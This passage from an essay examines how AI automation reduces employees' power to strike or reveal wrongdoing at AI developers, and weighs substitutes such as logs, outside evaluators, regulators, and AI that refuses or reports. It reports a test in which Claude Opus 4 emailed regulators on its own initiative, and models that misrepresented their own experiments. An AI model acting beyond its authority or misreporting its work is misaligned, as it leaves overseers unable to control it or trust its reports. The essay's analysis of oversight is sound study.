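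These results are limited because Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders had their own answers to the questions and knew that AI had written the submissions. Stronger models have also come out since, but the newest public models still have weaknesses. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

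During a strike, however, managers and researchers who stayed could choose the agents' questions, stop bad projects early and check the results, which is where the agents did worst. The experiments are good evidence that a developer still needs some people with research judgment, but not that it needs most of its current staff. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research and how much is improving results on a known measure, which agents do much better.

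Employees may not notice when they lose their leverage. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want to unionise now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable. Unionising now makes sense if they can use their temporary scarcity to win a lasting agreement, such as a rule that a human reviewer must approve each major training run. A promise to consult staff would be worth little once the company no longer feared a strike.

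### Fewer strikers and fewer witnesses

Automation can reduce employees' power to stop work and the number of people who see what the company is doing, though not necessarily at the same time. Suppose 50 employees know about a concealed accident, and each independently has a 2% chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If AI does most of the work and only five people know, the chance falls to about 10%.

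Those five might still have a lot of power if they went on strike. If only they can judge whether a training run is going well, the company may be unable to continue without them. For a while, automation could make a strike easier to organise and a disclosure much less likely. Later, AI may replace those five too.

Other arrangements could make up for the missing witnesses more easily than for the missing strikers.

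| Substitute | Can it reveal wrongdoing? | Can it stop the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Logs required by law | Yes, if someone independent reads them | No |
| Outside evaluators | Yes, within their access and contracts | No |
| A regulator | Yes, if it can inspect the company | Yes, if the law gives it that power |
| Required approval by a named employee | Yes, if that person speaks | Yes, until the company replaces that person |
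| AI that reports | Yes, but it may be mistaken or deceived | No |
| AI that refuses | Only if someone outside learns of the refusal | Yes, until the developer retrains or replaces it |

Logs of an AI agent's work may be better evidence than employees' memories. People can agree to hide an accident in a conversation that nobody records, whereas an agent's instructions and actions are easy to store. A developer could edit the logs, but a law could require it to deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's log with an outside body. An edited log would no longer match its fingerprint. This wouldn't show whether the original log was complete, and someone would still have to search millions of entries for the few that matter.

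Outside evaluators see only part of a company and cannot always publish what they learn. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under an NDA and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its findings. In the study of Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, a right that employees under ordinary NDAs rarely have.

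Stix and colleagues propose that companies create two bodies to oversee their own use of powerful models, and give selected government agencies safety documents before that use begins. California's SB 53 goes some way towards this by requiring the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries would help an official who knew what to ask, but the company writes them, and fewer employees may be left to point out omissions.

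### AI systems that refuse or report

If AI replaces the people who might have refused an order, developers could train the AI to refuse it too. Anthropic makes roughly this argument in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. It wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave, exclude uses such as persecution and mass surveillance.

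Both companies are much more restrictive about reporting. Anthropic accepts that an AI might in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders after exhausting other options. For now, it tells Claude to rule this out without authorisation, because Claude's judgment is not good enough and society has no system for handling such reports. Claude can still raise concerns with the people it works for or decline to continue. OpenAI lists whistleblowing among the goals its models must not adopt on their own.

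This caution partly reflects what models have done in tests. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to email, showed it made-up evidence that a company was falsifying drug trials, and told it to act boldly. The model emailed regulators. Many people would have approved if the evidence had been real, but if someone had planted it to damage the company, the model would have sent out a false accusation along with confidential documents.

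The case for letting AI report wrongdoing is that it may one day be the only witness. It also has no salary, shares or visa to lose, so the threats that silence employees would not work on it. However, the developer can retrain it, and some models are unreliable witnesses. In Epoch AI's test, Sol and Fable 5 misrepresented their own experiments, though Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind in their test.

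Even a fairly accurate model could overwhelm investigators with false reports. Suppose AI agents carry out 100 million tasks, of which 100 involve serious wrongdoing. If the model reports 90% of those and wrongly reports one in 10,000 of the others, it makes 90 true reports and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its reports are true. Investigators might soon stop reading them. The prosecutors in the Hamburg experiment similarly investigated fewer reports once many were false.

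Mistaken refusals usually do less harm, because a person can examine the request and do the task without AI. But a dishonest executive could get around a justified refusal in the same way, or divide the work so that no single agent's task reveals its purpose. Someone could also mislead a model into treating an illegal order as a lawful response to an emergency, since models often cannot verify users' claims.

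Employees differ in how much they will tolerate, so an order that most of them would follow may still reach someone who refuses. Thousands of copies of one model will tend to respond alike. This could make a well-trained model a stronger check than people, because refusal would not depend on one copy being willing to go first. But a single change to the model's training could remove all the refusals. Anthropic's constitution applies only to its mainstream models, and the company has others for specialised purposes. Outsiders who want to know whether refusal works as a check therefore need to test the models a developer uses in-house, including after each update.

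A safer form of reporting would let a model send a concern, with the relevant logs, to recipients the company had approved in advance. The recipients would decide whether to investigate, and the model would not contact journalists or regulators itself. If every recipient worked for the chief executive, this system would have the same weakness as an internal hotline. Sending a copy to an outside evaluator would help if the evaluator had the right to alert a regulator.
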